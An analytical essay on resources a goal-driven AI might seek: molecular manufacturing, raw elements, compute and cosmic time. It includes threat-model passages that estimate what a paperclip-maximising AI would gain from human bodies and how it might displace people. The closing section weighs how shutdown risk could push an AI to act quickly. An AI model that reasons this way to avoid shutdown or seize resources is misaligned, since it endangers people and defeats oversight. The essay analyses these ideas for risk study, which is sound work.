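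Two years later Drexler and Smalley argued the point in letters, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers. They would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do, and the atoms inside those molecules would stay bonded to their neighbours. Smalley argued that enzymes work only in water, so machines that relied on them could never make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. Machines that worked without water, he said, would need a kind of chemistry that chemists had not discovered in centuries.

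Drexler answered that controlling the position of molecules would serve much of the function of water and enzymes, because molecules that never meet can't react in unwanted ways. Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He thought only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

The number of reactions that positional assembly could perform matters more to the argument about resources than whether it is possible at all. A factory limited to a few reactions might work perfectly and still convert matter into only a few products.

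The US Congress asked the National Academies to study molecular manufacturing. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but that nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas in experiments. It concluded that the speed, error rate and efficiency such systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding experiments. It compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space rockets and to modern studies of space elevators. Engineers later built the rockets, but nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison doesn't settle whether molecular manufacturing is feasible.

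Open Philanthropy later found no generally accepted proof or refutation of the idea. Most of the people it interviewed thought some form of molecular manufacturing was possible in principle, although the physicist Philip Moriarty expected it to work with only a limited range of materials.

### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

The most direct tests so far come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. The company's researchers reverse this by standing tall molecules on a surface and moving a broad, flat silicon probe over them. Each molecule acts first as a tip that images the probe, then as a tool that adds atoms to the probe or removes them. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) described using a molecule to pull a hydrogen atom off the probe, and listed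 bringing several molecules to the same spot in turn among the remaining challenges.

By May 2026 the company could place carbon on silicon two atoms at a time, in a vacuum at 4 K. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) describe the work in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. Their largest pattern was an X of 18 carbon atoms. They also made chains of four atoms by bonding new carbon to carbon already in place. The four kinds of step they measured succeeded between 84% and 97% of the time.

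A month later, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reported adding carbon to bare silicon and removing silicon atoms from it. The first tool, which contained a germanium atom, added carbon in 107 of 197 attempts and often removed a silicon atom instead. The researchers replaced the germanium with carbon and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, and they used it to take out about ten atoms in sequence.

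The molecules mostly reacted as the researchers intended without water or enzymes, which counts heavily against Smalley's view that dry, positional chemistry would usually go wrong. His prediction of a short list has held up better. The reactions in these papers add pairs of carbon atoms or remove single atoms of hydrogen or silicon, which is a long way from making a steel spring or a working chip.

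Reliability is a further obstacle. Drexler's smallest proposed assembler has about 20 million atoms and, according to Freitas and Merkle, could tolerate one error in 10⁸ operations, while the target for more mature designs would be one in 10¹⁵. If placing each atom took one operation, an error rate of one in 10⁸ would give an 82% chance of building the assembler without a mistake. At the 97% success rate of Cowie and colleagues' best step, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is under 5%. Even 163 successes in a row can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 2%. Error correction would help, and Blue and colleagues made a start by removing stray silicon atoms from the surface. But each of their tools can deliver or remove only one load before the operator has to find another tool.

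Some early forecasts of nanotechnology were far too early. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected a nanotechnology catastrophe between 2003 and 2015, according to the forum post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*. AI systems such as AlphaFold have since learned to predict the structures of many proteins, and others design new ones. Drexler, in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, thinks this has reopened his original route, but says that the chain of developments still needed "remains long". Protein folding was therefore only one of the obstacles. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's one-week scenario, which involved a much faster and more general intelligence. Drexler also expects AI to determine the speed of progress from here, so the slow progress of the past 40 years is a weak guide to the next ten.

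### What a body, a rock and a chip contain

Even a perfect molecular factory couldn't turn one element into another. It would rely on chemical reactions, which change the bonds between atoms but not their nuclei, and the nucleus determines whether an atom is carbon or iron. The factory could turn coal into diamond because both are mostly carbon. It could make a silicon chip from sand, which contains silicon, by removing the oxygen, but it couldn't make one from pure carbon.

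The table gives approximate percentages by mass.

| Element | Human body | Crustal rock | Silicon chip without packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 65 | 46 | under 1 |
| Carbon | 18 | 0.02 | trace |
| Hydrogen | 10 | 0.1 | trace |
| Nitrogen | 3 | 0.002 | trace |
| Phosphorus | 1 | 0.1 | trace |
| Iron | 0.006 | 5 | trace |
| Silicon | 0.002 | 28 | over 95 |
| Copper | 0.0001 | 0.006 | about 1 |

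A 70-kilogram body contains only a gram or two of silicon, about enough for one large processor chip. Five grams of ordinary rock contain as much. But rock is a poor source of the carbon and nitrogen that make up much of a body's dry weight.

Drexler's own proposal uses a limited set of elements. In conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2015), he describes feedstocks made of elements from the upper right of the periodic table, such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. The Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability* predicts that the only wastes from an advanced process will be "leftover atoms resulting from a bad mix of raw materials". This implies that a factory can't turn surplus atoms into the ones it lacks.

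Small amounts of an element can matter. Freitas and Merkle describe a proposed assembler that makes its products entirely from carbon and hydrogen. To copy itself, it also needs 30 atoms each of silicon and tin, or of similar elements, for the tips of its tools. Freitas and Merkle call these imports "vitamins". With only acetylene, a gas made of carbon and hydrogen, the assembler could keep making products but could never copy itself.

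An agent that cares what a product does, rather than what it contains, can often avoid a shortage of one element by using another. Copper, aluminium and carbon nanotubes all conduct electricity, for example, and an agent that wants computation can use any material that makes good enough computers. Substitution is much harder when the goal specifies the element, such as making gold bars, or when the agent needs a property of the nucleus, as in a uranium reactor.

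### Four grams of iron

Suppose an AI wants to make as many steel paperclips as possible, and each weighs one gram. A human body contains about 4 grams of iron, enough for four paperclips. The iron in all 8.3 billion people comes to

8.3 × 10⁹ × 4 grams ≈ 33,000 tonnes

The world's steelworks produce about 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year, or 3,600 tonnes a minute, so they make that much in less than ten minutes. A cube of average crustal rock 62 metres across contains the same amount of iron.

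Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it needs some resources at the start but causes no permanent loss of resources. Their example is building solar panels, which eventually generate as much energy as was used to make them. Four grams of steel costs about a quarter of a US cent. Extracting iron from people would be a cheap lunch only if the AI could capture and process a person for less than that, and even then its machines might produce more iron by mining ore.

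The result changes if the AI's goal allows paperclips made of carbon. A body contains about 12.6 kilograms of carbon, enough for 25,000 paperclips if each were made from half a gram of some springy form of it. That is over 6,000 times as many as the body's iron would supply. So Yudkowsky's remark is much closer to the truth for an AI that has molecular manufacturing and is flexible about materials. People would still be a small part of its supply, since all of humanity contains around 100 million tonnes of carbon and the atmosphere contains about 900 billion tonnes. An AI that wanted every possible paperclip would eventually have a use for the carbon in both, but other factors would also affect whether it spared people.

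### Transmutation and fuel

Nuclear reactions can turn one element into another, but only with great difficulty. Between 2015 and 2018, physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, turned lead into about 29 trillionths of a gram of gold in the Large Hadron Collider.

Turning silicon into iron would release energy, about 30 billion joules per gram. The difficulty for an AI short of iron is that nuclei repel one another, and in massive stars the conversion happens only in the core, at around 3 billion kelvin. An AI that could do the same would gain far more from the energy than from the iron, since conventional steelmaking uses only about 20,000 joules per gram. Making 33,000 tonnes of iron this way would release about 10²¹ joules, more than the world's energy consumption in a year.

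Elements much heavier than iron take energy to make. Turning iron into gold would require at least 25,000 kilowatt-hours per gram, even with perfect equipment. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost at least $2,500, many times the price of the gold.

An agent might do better to use unwanted matter as fuel. The energy it could get from a 70-kilogram body varies enormously with its technology:

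| Process | Energy in kilowatt-hours | Technology needed |
|---|---|---|
| Burn the fat, protein and carbohydrate | 170 | A furnace |
| Fuse the deuterium, a rare heavy form of hydrogen | 210,000 | A better fusion reactor than any now running |
| Fuse all the hydrogen into helium | 1.2 billion | No practical reactor design exists |
| Convert the whole mass into energy | 1.7 trillion | No practical method exists |

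Matter's composition stops affecting its value as fuel only in the last case, where a kilogram of granite yields as much energy as a kilogram of human tissue. Sandberg and colleagues had this kind of conversion in mind when they calculated what a civilisation could do with the mass-energy of the Earth. People make up less than one part in ten trillion of the Earth's mass, so they would be an almost negligible part of the supply for an agent capable of this conversion.

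### Conclusions that need any matter to do

The claim that an AI could use any matter as a resource is a strong premise. It requires either a molecular factory that can make a very wide range of products and substitute available elements for missing ones, or a way to convert mass directly into energy. Several of the more dramatic conclusions about AI depend on it. Without this premise, an AI would have little reason to value human bodies as raw material, couldn't treat every rock in the solar system as a potential computer, and would take much longer to become independent of human suppliers.

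Engineered biology would support a weaker premise. Bacteria and plants already copy themselves using sunlight or sugar, air, water and minerals, and an AI that could redesign them might grow fuels, plastics or timber on a huge scale. The redesigned organisms still couldn't make the things on Smalley's list of what biology can't produce, such as steel and silicon crystals. But the human body has the right elements for this technology. Human bodies together contain nearly 6 million tonnes of phosphorus, which every living cell needs. The world's mines would take about two months to produce that much, compared with ten minutes for the iron in human bodies. An AI that controlled the mines would still have a larger and more convenient source of phosphorus.

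An AI with enough robots could dig ore, smelt metal and build more robots without any new chemistry, though far more slowly than Drexler's factory could copy itself. Drexler now argues that advances in robotics, production capacity and automated research point in the same direction as molecular manufacturing, "with broadly similar implications". He is right about the danger of conflict over materials. An open-cast mine can displace a village to reach the ore underneath, even though nobody wants the atoms in the villagers' bodies. An AI that needed a great deal of metal could displace people in the same way, with existing equipment.

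An AI might also stop at ordinary industry by choice. Bostrom lists reasons why even a superintelligence with no rivals might leave a technology undeveloped, including that development would take too many resources for the expected benefit, or that the technology could threaten the superintelligence's own stability. An AI with a modest building project might find steel and concrete good enough, while one that wanted to fill the solar system with computers would have much more reason to do the research.

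In ordinary industry, matter consists of separate resources, each with its own deposits and processing plants. An AI that makes batteries needs lithium or sodium, while one that makes chips needs very pure silicon. Neither can use the other's stockpile except by selling it. Someone who doesn't know an AI's goals could predict that it will want materials if it builds things, but not which ones.

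## Compute as a resource made from matter and energy

Manufacturing usually narrows a material's uses. Steel can be made into many things, but a steel saucepan is useful mainly for cooking. Computers look like an exception, because a finished computer can help with far more goals than the silicon and copper used to make it. Compute is therefore a strong candidate for the most general resource an agent could own.

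### One machine for every program

The argument depends on a result that the mathematician Alan Turing published in 1936. He imagined simple calculating machines that each followed a fixed table of rules, so one might add numbers and another might sort them. He showed how to write any such table as a string of symbols, then designed a universal machine that could read the string and do what the original machine would do. Modern computers hold their programs in memory alongside the data, so an owner can switch a computer from sorting invoices to calculating digits of pi without changing the hardware.

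Universality guarantees that a computer with enough memory can run any program, but not that the program will finish in time to be useful. Suppose a language model needs 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one word. A 1982 home computer with enough added storage could produce the same word, but at a thousand operations a second it would take more than six years.

For decades, general-purpose computers were usually the best ones to buy. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. As *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) explains, anyone who designed a specialised chip risked seeing the next generation of general-purpose chips overtake it. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) reports that general-purpose processors replaced specialised ones in many supercomputers, and that general-purpose computing displaced much of photography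 and newspaper publishing.

### Chips built for one kind of work

A general-purpose processor uses extra energy to be flexible. Before it can add two numbers, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and bring the numbers to the right circuit. A chip that only adds can skip most of these steps. *21st Century Computer Architecture* (2016) points out that accelerators, chips customised for a narrow class of functions, can be orders of magnitude more efficient because they leave out the machinery that provides generality. According to *Arch2030* (2016), they can use up to 10,000 times less energy per operation than software on a general-purpose chip.

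The drawback of a specialised chip is that its design cost has to be recovered from fewer applications, as *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018) notes. If a chip costs $100 million to design and saves one cent of electricity per task, it pays for itself only after ten billion tasks. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) gives the same reason why many specialised designs have never left the laboratory, although they run faster.

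This trade-off affects which hardware agents with different goals would want. An agent with a varied workload, or one that doesn't yet know what it will need to calculate, has good reason to buy general-purpose machines. But an agent that wants as many digits of pi as possible will repeat the same few operations so many times that a chip built only for them would be well worth making. An agent that wants to count grains of sand would have no use for that chip. Agents with open-ended goals might therefore want the same computers when they have few of them, but different ones as they expand to a much larger scale.

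Some machines are already as narrow as this. A Bitcoin miner calculates only one mathematical function, and an owner who doesn't want bitcoins can benefit only by selling them or the machine. Quantum computers would also have limited uses. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* notes that they are no faster than ordinary computers at sorting and certain other tasks. But work on a specialised machine can have wider benefits. *The GRAPE-4, a Teraflops Stellar Dynamics Computer* describes a machine for calculating the motions of stars. It says that physicists who built such machines had to get many processors working on one problem together, and that their experience influenced the design of general-purpose parallel computers.

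AI chips fall between the two extremes. They can run many kinds of program, but they are especially good at multiplying large grids of low-precision numbers, which is most of what a neural network does. By Nvidia's specifications, its Blackwell Ultra chip performs about 15 quadrillion operations a second on four-bit numbers. On the 64-bit numbers that many physics simulations need, it performs little more than a trillion, roughly 10,000 times fewer. The same chip would therefore be much less useful to an engineer simulating a bridge than to a company running a chatbot.

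Within AI research, such chips move easily from one use to another. OpenAI reported a natural experiment in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). On 7 August, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, hardware allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed. Work that researchers shifted to other models offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concluded that compute stays "valuable and flexible" under new restrictions. The evidence is good, but it concerns closely related uses that suit the same chips.

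### Bandwidth and Amdahl's law

A processor can work only as fast as data reaches it. Blackwell Ultra can read about 8 trillion bytes a second from its memory, and it can perform roughly 1,900 four-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte. When a language model writes for a single user, the chip has to read nearly every number in the model to produce each word or part of a word. Each four-bit number fills half a byte and is used in two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the chip performs only four operations per byte and runs at about 0.2% of its rated speed. A company can avoid most of this waste by serving several hundred users together, because the chip can then use each number many times per read. An agent following a single long chain of thought can't do this, so it gets much less from the same hardware.

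Adding more processors brings another limit, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967. Let p be the fraction of a task's running time that can be divided among processors, and N the number of processors. The task then runs faster than on one processor by a factor of

Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Suppose a calculation takes 100 hours on one processor. For 95 of those hours, its steps don't depend on one another, so any number of processors can share them. In the other five hours, each step needs the result of the one before.

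| Processors | Hours needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 19.6 |
| No limit | 5 | 20 |

The first nine extra processors save more than 85 hours. Going from 100 processors to 1,000 saves only 51 minutes, and no number of them can bring the time below five hours.

Amdahl's law applies to the time needed for one fixed task. An agent with 1,000 processors could also run 1,000 such calculations at once and finish them all in 100 hours. Extra compute is therefore much more useful to an agent that wants many results than to one that urgently needs a single result. Faster processors would shorten the five hours too, so 1,000 slow processors are a poor substitute for one that is 1,000 times faster.

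### From a kilogram of matter to operations

Physics limits how much compute an agent could get from its matter. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd 2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd started from a result in quantum mechanics. A system with average energy E needs at least a time

Δt = πħ / 2E

to change into a state that is fully distinguishable from its present one. Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. Flipping a bit from 0 to 1 is a change of this kind, so a computer with energy E can perform at most

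2E / πħ

operations a second. By Einstein's formula E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the energy among more components doesn't raise the total. With N components, each has 1/N of the energy and runs at 1/N of the speed.

A computer's memory capacity depends on its entropy, because the number of distinguishable states it can be in limits how much information it can store. Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter occupying one litre could hold about 2 × 10³¹ bits. To use all of this memory, the computer would have to turn its matter into radiation at more than 500 million kelvin, which Lloyd compared to a thermonuclear explosion. He also estimated that a much less extreme design, which stores one bit on each atomic nucleus of ordinary matter, could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

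A rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips weighs around one and a half tonnes, which gives the first figure in this comparison:

| Computer | Operations per second per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Rack of AI chips (2026) | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Ordinary matter with one bit per nucleus | about 10⁴⁰ |
| Matter with all its mass-energy in use | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ |

The energy in Lloyd's formula is energy that the computer contains and could, in principle, reuse forever. Engineers instead rate chips by the energy they consume. Blackwell Ultra draws about 1,400 watts and performs roughly 10¹³ four-bit operations per joule.

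Lloyd's estimate of the power needed to remove errors gives a comparable figure for his computer. Even if fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong, the computer would need 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the total output of the Sun. That is about 10²⁴ operations per joule, or 100 billion times as many as the chip performs. The real gap is somewhat smaller, since one four-bit calculation involves dozens of elementary logical operations. Lloyd saw this power requirement as a reason to run the computer well below its maximum speed, and he stressed that nobody may ever reach these limits. At room temperature, the Landauer limit sets a tighter bound for machines that erase bits as they work.

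These gaps affect whether an agent that wants compute should start by collecting matter. Taking over a second planet as large as the first would at most double its compute. Improving its computers tenfold would give it five times as much as that without any new territory, and Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter leaves room for 25 such improvements. An agent might therefore spend a long time on research before it needed much more matter. Once it had run out of improvements, though, only more matter and energy would help, and each kilogram would be worth far more to it than to us.

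Even at the physical limits, compute would not be completely fungible, because two agents with a kilogram of matter each would build different computers if they had different problems to solve. In Lloyd's one-litre computer, a bit could flip about ten billion times while a signal crossed from one side to the other. The machine would therefore be excellent for problems with many independent parts but poor for long chains of dependent steps. To handle such chains better, Lloyd would compress the computer, which would reduce its memory. Compressed to the extreme, it would become a black hole with the same maximum speed but only about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits of memory, though it may not be possible to compute with a black hole at all.

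### Compute in place of researchers

Compute can't be converted back into the energy used to produce it. A data centre turns its electricity into heat, and unused chip time can't be saved for later. An agent can store only the results of computation, such as a proof, a design or a trained model. To get anything else from compute, it has to use or sell those results.

Skilled labour is now one of the most important things that compute can replace, and AI companies have begun to measure how well it does so in their own research. In the September report, OpenAI described using an AI classifier to examine sessions in which its researchers had given real work to coding agents. The classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded wherever it could find out how the task had ended, and OpenAI grouped tasks by how long a person would have needed. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI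 2026), published that November, used an updated method to estimate how often agents succeeded without human intervention.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so better models may not account for the whole increase.

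The rates also differed by kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models.

A simple calculation shows how much this difference matters. Suppose a researcher has 100 tasks of each kind, each of which would take her three hours, and she checks every result and redoes the failures. If a check takes 15 minutes, agents save her 212 of the 300 hours on the monitoring tasks and 50 hours on the coding tasks. If a check takes 45 minutes, they still save 162 hours on monitoring but nothing on coding. In general, delegation saves her time only if

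Success rate > checking time / time to do the task herself

More compute can sometimes make up for a low success rate by letting an agent retry a task, provided that a computer can check the results and each attempt is independent. An agent that succeeds 25% of the time then has about a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of succeeding at least once in four attempts. Retrying doesn't help when the agent gets stuck in the same place every time, because the attempts are then not independent.

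Researchers at OpenAI have clearly found work that makes the exchange worthwhile. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, up 62% from September. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds that the value of this use has recently doubled about once a month. Some of the rise may come from a switch to more expensive models, so it doesn't measure how much more work the agents do.

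In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep frontier agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that 101 people took part and that the question concerned three months of access. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that compute can already replace a substantial part of a research team.

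The length of the tasks that agents can handle depends on how reliable they have to be. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's data with forecasts based on benchmarks, which mostly consist of tidy tasks with clear answers. His figures imply that the agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks that would take a person about 12 minutes, while an extrapolation from benchmarks suggests nearly 27 hours. Some failures may have occurred on tasks that nobody could have completed. Even so, his comparison is a good reason not to infer from a benchmark how much labour a given amount of compute will replace at work.

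The least automated parts of a job limit how much faster the whole job can go. If agents could do 80% of a research project instantly and people still had to do the rest, the project would go only five times faster, by Amdahl's law. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a much smaller change at Anthropic, whose models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. The two figures come from different companies and measure different things, but we would expect a gap like this if agents sped up some parts of research more than others.

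These bottlenecks may not be permanent. The success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months. OpenAI's researchers sampled the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited those ideas to people, but said that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. The rates at which compute replaces labour are therefore changing quickly, and compute may do better next year at jobs it does badly today.

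### Goals that need diggers or data

Some goals take very little calculation. Suppose an agent wants to move 1,000 tonnes of gravel to the top of a 10-metre bank. Lifting it requires at least

10⁶ kg × 9.8 m/s² × 10 m = 9.8 × 10⁷ joules

or about 27 kilowatt-hours. A laptop could plan the digger's route in seconds. A data centre might find a slightly better route, but no plan can reduce the work of lifting below 27 kilowatt-hours, and neither computer can lift any gravel. The agent would gain far more from a second digger.

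Larger projects offer more scope for calculation. If a house takes 20 days to design and 180 to build, unlimited compute for the design alone would shorten the project by 10%. Better scheduling might also shorten the building work, and an agent with robots could use compute to control them. Compute and machinery are complements here, since a good control program makes each robot more useful but doesn't replace it. An agent with computers but no machinery could rent out the computers and hire builders, as long as there were customers and builders.

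A similar limit applies when an agent lacks a fact about the world. Let X be the unknown fact, Y the data that the agent has, and Z anything that it calculates from Y. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, in bits. Calculation can bring out what the data contain about X but can't add to it. Suppose one of eight caves contains water, and each is equally likely to be the one. Finding the right cave takes three bits of information. If a map rules out four caves and reveals nothing about the rest, it supplies one bit, and no amount of calculation will supply the other two. Somebody has to go and look.

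Agents seldom extract everything from the data they have, so compute can replace many experiments. Because AlphaFold's developers trained it on more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out, it can predict the structures of proteins that nobody has examined. Astronomers can't experiment on a star cluster, but they know the law of gravity, so a computer like GRAPE-4 can calculate how the cluster will change. In both cases, earlier observations supplied what the calculation needed.

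When existing knowledge doesn't answer a question, compute helps mainly by improving the choice of experiment. An agent that wants to know whether a new drug prevents strokes over five years could use compute to pick the most promising molecule and design a trial with fewer patients. If nothing already known predicts the drug's long-term effects, the agent would still have to run the trial for five years.

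## Time and the shrinking reachable universe

An agent that has to run a drug trial for five years needs time as well as compute. Omohundro and Bostrom both list time among the basic resources, but it is unusual because an agent can't store or sell an hour as it could a tonne of copper, or get the hour back once it has passed. When people talk of buying time, they usually mean paying somebody else to do the work. Faster processors don't add time either, though they let an agent think more in each hour. An agent can get more time only by starting earlier or lasting longer, so wanting time is hard to separate from wanting to survive.

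Time is valuable only for what an agent does with it. A prisoner may have more free hours than a surgeon and be able to do much less with them. Time is also not fungible, since someone trying to catch the 9:15 train can't use an hour after it leaves in place of an hour before. Time can replace other resources to some extent, as when an agent saves energy by computing slowly. But waiting also shrinks the resources available to an agent with ambitions beyond its own planet, because the expansion of the universe steadily reduces how much matter and energy it could ever reach.

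### Why some visible galaxies are already out of reach

Distant galaxies are moving away from us, and those twice as far away recede twice as fast. Cosmologists explain this by the expansion of space, which separates galaxies like marks on a stretching rubber band. The expansion is speeding up, which cosmologists attribute to dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space. In their standard model, ΛCDM, dark energy has a constant density, and the gaps between groups of galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years.

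Suppose the gaps were already doubling at that rate when a light signal left Earth. On a map of where the galaxies are today, the signal would cover about 8.7 billion light years in its first 12 billion years. Every gap would then be twice as wide, so in the next 12 billion years it would cover only half as much of the map, then a quarter, and so on. However long it travelled, it would never get past 17.3 billion light years. In general, the limit is

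D = c ∫ dt / a(t)

where c is the speed of light, a(t) is the size of the gaps relative to today, and the integral runs from now into the infinite future. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, used the measured expansion to calculate a limit of 16.5 billion light years.

This boundary is called the event horizon. The reachable universe, the region that a probe launched now could ever reach, must lie inside it and so contains at most about 20 billion galaxies. A probe that maintained a tenth of the speed of light could go only a tenth as far as light, and so could reach only a thousandth as much matter.

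We can see galaxies beyond the event horizon because their light set out long ago, when they were much closer. A signal leaving Earth now would have to cross a far wider gap that keeps growing. The observable region extends to 46.4 billion light years, and fewer than 5% of its galaxies are still within reach. Astronomers can tell which ones from redshift, a measure of how much the universe's expansion has stretched a galaxy's light. By Ord's figures, every galaxy with a redshift above 1.8 is out of reach. Richard Gott and colleagues had put the limit at 1.69 in *A Map of the Universe*, using earlier measurements.

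The horizon shrinks by about one light year a year on the same map, and about three galaxies a year pass permanently out of reach. That is roughly one part in five billion of the region's volume. Ord's estimates of the loss from longer delays imply that an agent could still reach these shares of today's total:

| Delay before setting out | Share of galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
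| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | 0.0000003% |

After 150 billion years, only the Local Group would remain reachable. It consists of the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies, and gravity holds it together despite the expansion of the universe.

### Whether dark energy is weakening

These figures assume that dark energy stays constant. Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number w, its pressure divided by its energy density, and constant dark energy has w = −1. If w stays between −1 and −1/3, the expansion keeps accelerating and the number of reachable galaxies is still finite. If w rises above −1/3 for good, the expansion slows and a probe could eventually reach any galaxy. If w stays below −1, the expansion will one day tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms.

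If w differed slightly from −1, little would change. With w fixed at −0.9 and Ord's other values unchanged, the event horizon would be about 19.4 billion light years away and the yearly loss would be one part in 6.5 billion.

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps millions of galaxies to measure how fast space expanded at different times. Its 2025 results, combined with observations of supernovae and of radiation left over from the Big Bang, suggest that dark energy is changing. In *Does DESI point towards transient cosmic acceleration?*, Ahmad, Hussain and colleagues (2026) put the strength of this evidence at 2.6 to 3.9 sigma, depending on which supernovae the analysis includes. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a signal that strong about once in 100 tries at the lower end and once in 10,000 at the upper. Physicists usually want 5 sigma before they announce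 a discovery.

Most analyses of this kind use a simple formula:

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

*Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) reports that the data favour a w₀ above −1 and a negative wₐ, so w has been rising. If the formula held forever, w would rise past −1/3 as space grew, the expansion would stop accelerating and there would be no event horizon. But Ahmad and colleagues warn that the formula can give unphysical results in the far future. They propose another in which the acceleration is temporary, and find inconclusive to weak evidence for it over constant dark energy. The evidence is stronger for a third formula, in which w eventually settles at a fixed value, with moderate support from two of the three supernova collections. Formulas that fit the same observations can therefore give different predictions of what will be reachable.

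Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether dark energy is changing. A catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovae supported this, as Lea (2026) reported in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*. Another result moved some of the evidence back towards ΛCDM, in which dark energy is constant, according to Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026). For now, the expansion of the universe is still accelerating, and Lea's *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026) describes a failed challenge to this.

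On balance, DESI's results weaken the case for hurrying, because they make it more likely that galaxies will stay within reach for longer. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) mentions a "Big Crunch", in which the expansion reverses and the universe collapses. This is a remote possibility, but it would strengthen the case for hurrying by giving every agent a deadline.

### The cost of a century's delay

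In absolute terms, the losses from delay are enormous. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated them for the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies around our own, which he took to contain 10¹³ stars. With advanced molecular nanotechnology, he supposed, a civilisation could get 10⁴² operations a second from each star. If simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷, the supercluster could support

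10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

lives at once. Each century of delay therefore costs about 10³⁸ potential lives, or some 10²⁹ a second. Even with 10 billion biological people around each star and no simulated ones, the loss would be over ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom argues that anyone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible should put avoiding catastrophe ahead of advancing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny share of what they offer, whereas a catastrophe could lose all of it. He calculates that cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, likewise rejects a "grand strategy of haste" because the proportion lost each year is so small.

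The same reasoning applies to any agent whose goal grows in proportion to its resources, such as one that wants as many paperclips as possible. Let p be its chance of settling the reachable universe, and R the resources it would gain. It values the attempt at pR. Waiting T years reduces R by a fraction of about T/(5 × 10⁹), as long as T is much less than a billion. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if

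proportional rise in p > T / (5 × 10⁹)

For a century, the right-hand side is 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one part in 50 million. An agent with a 50% chance of success should wait if a century of preparation would raise that chance above 50.000001%. If preparation raised the chance to 51%, the agent's expected resources would rise by 2%, a million times what it would lose by waiting.

Stars also burn fuel in the meantime, but this barely changes the result. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so in a century it emits about one part in 100 million of its lifetime's light.

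Delay can also be harmful for other reasons. Suppose that each year there is a one in a million chance that somebody shuts the agent down or that a rival gets permanently ahead of it. Over a century, this reduces its chance of success by about one part in 10,000, which is 5,000 times the loss from cosmic expansion. An AI system might therefore have good reason to act quickly because of the people and rivals around it, but if it were secure, it could wait a very long time and lose little.

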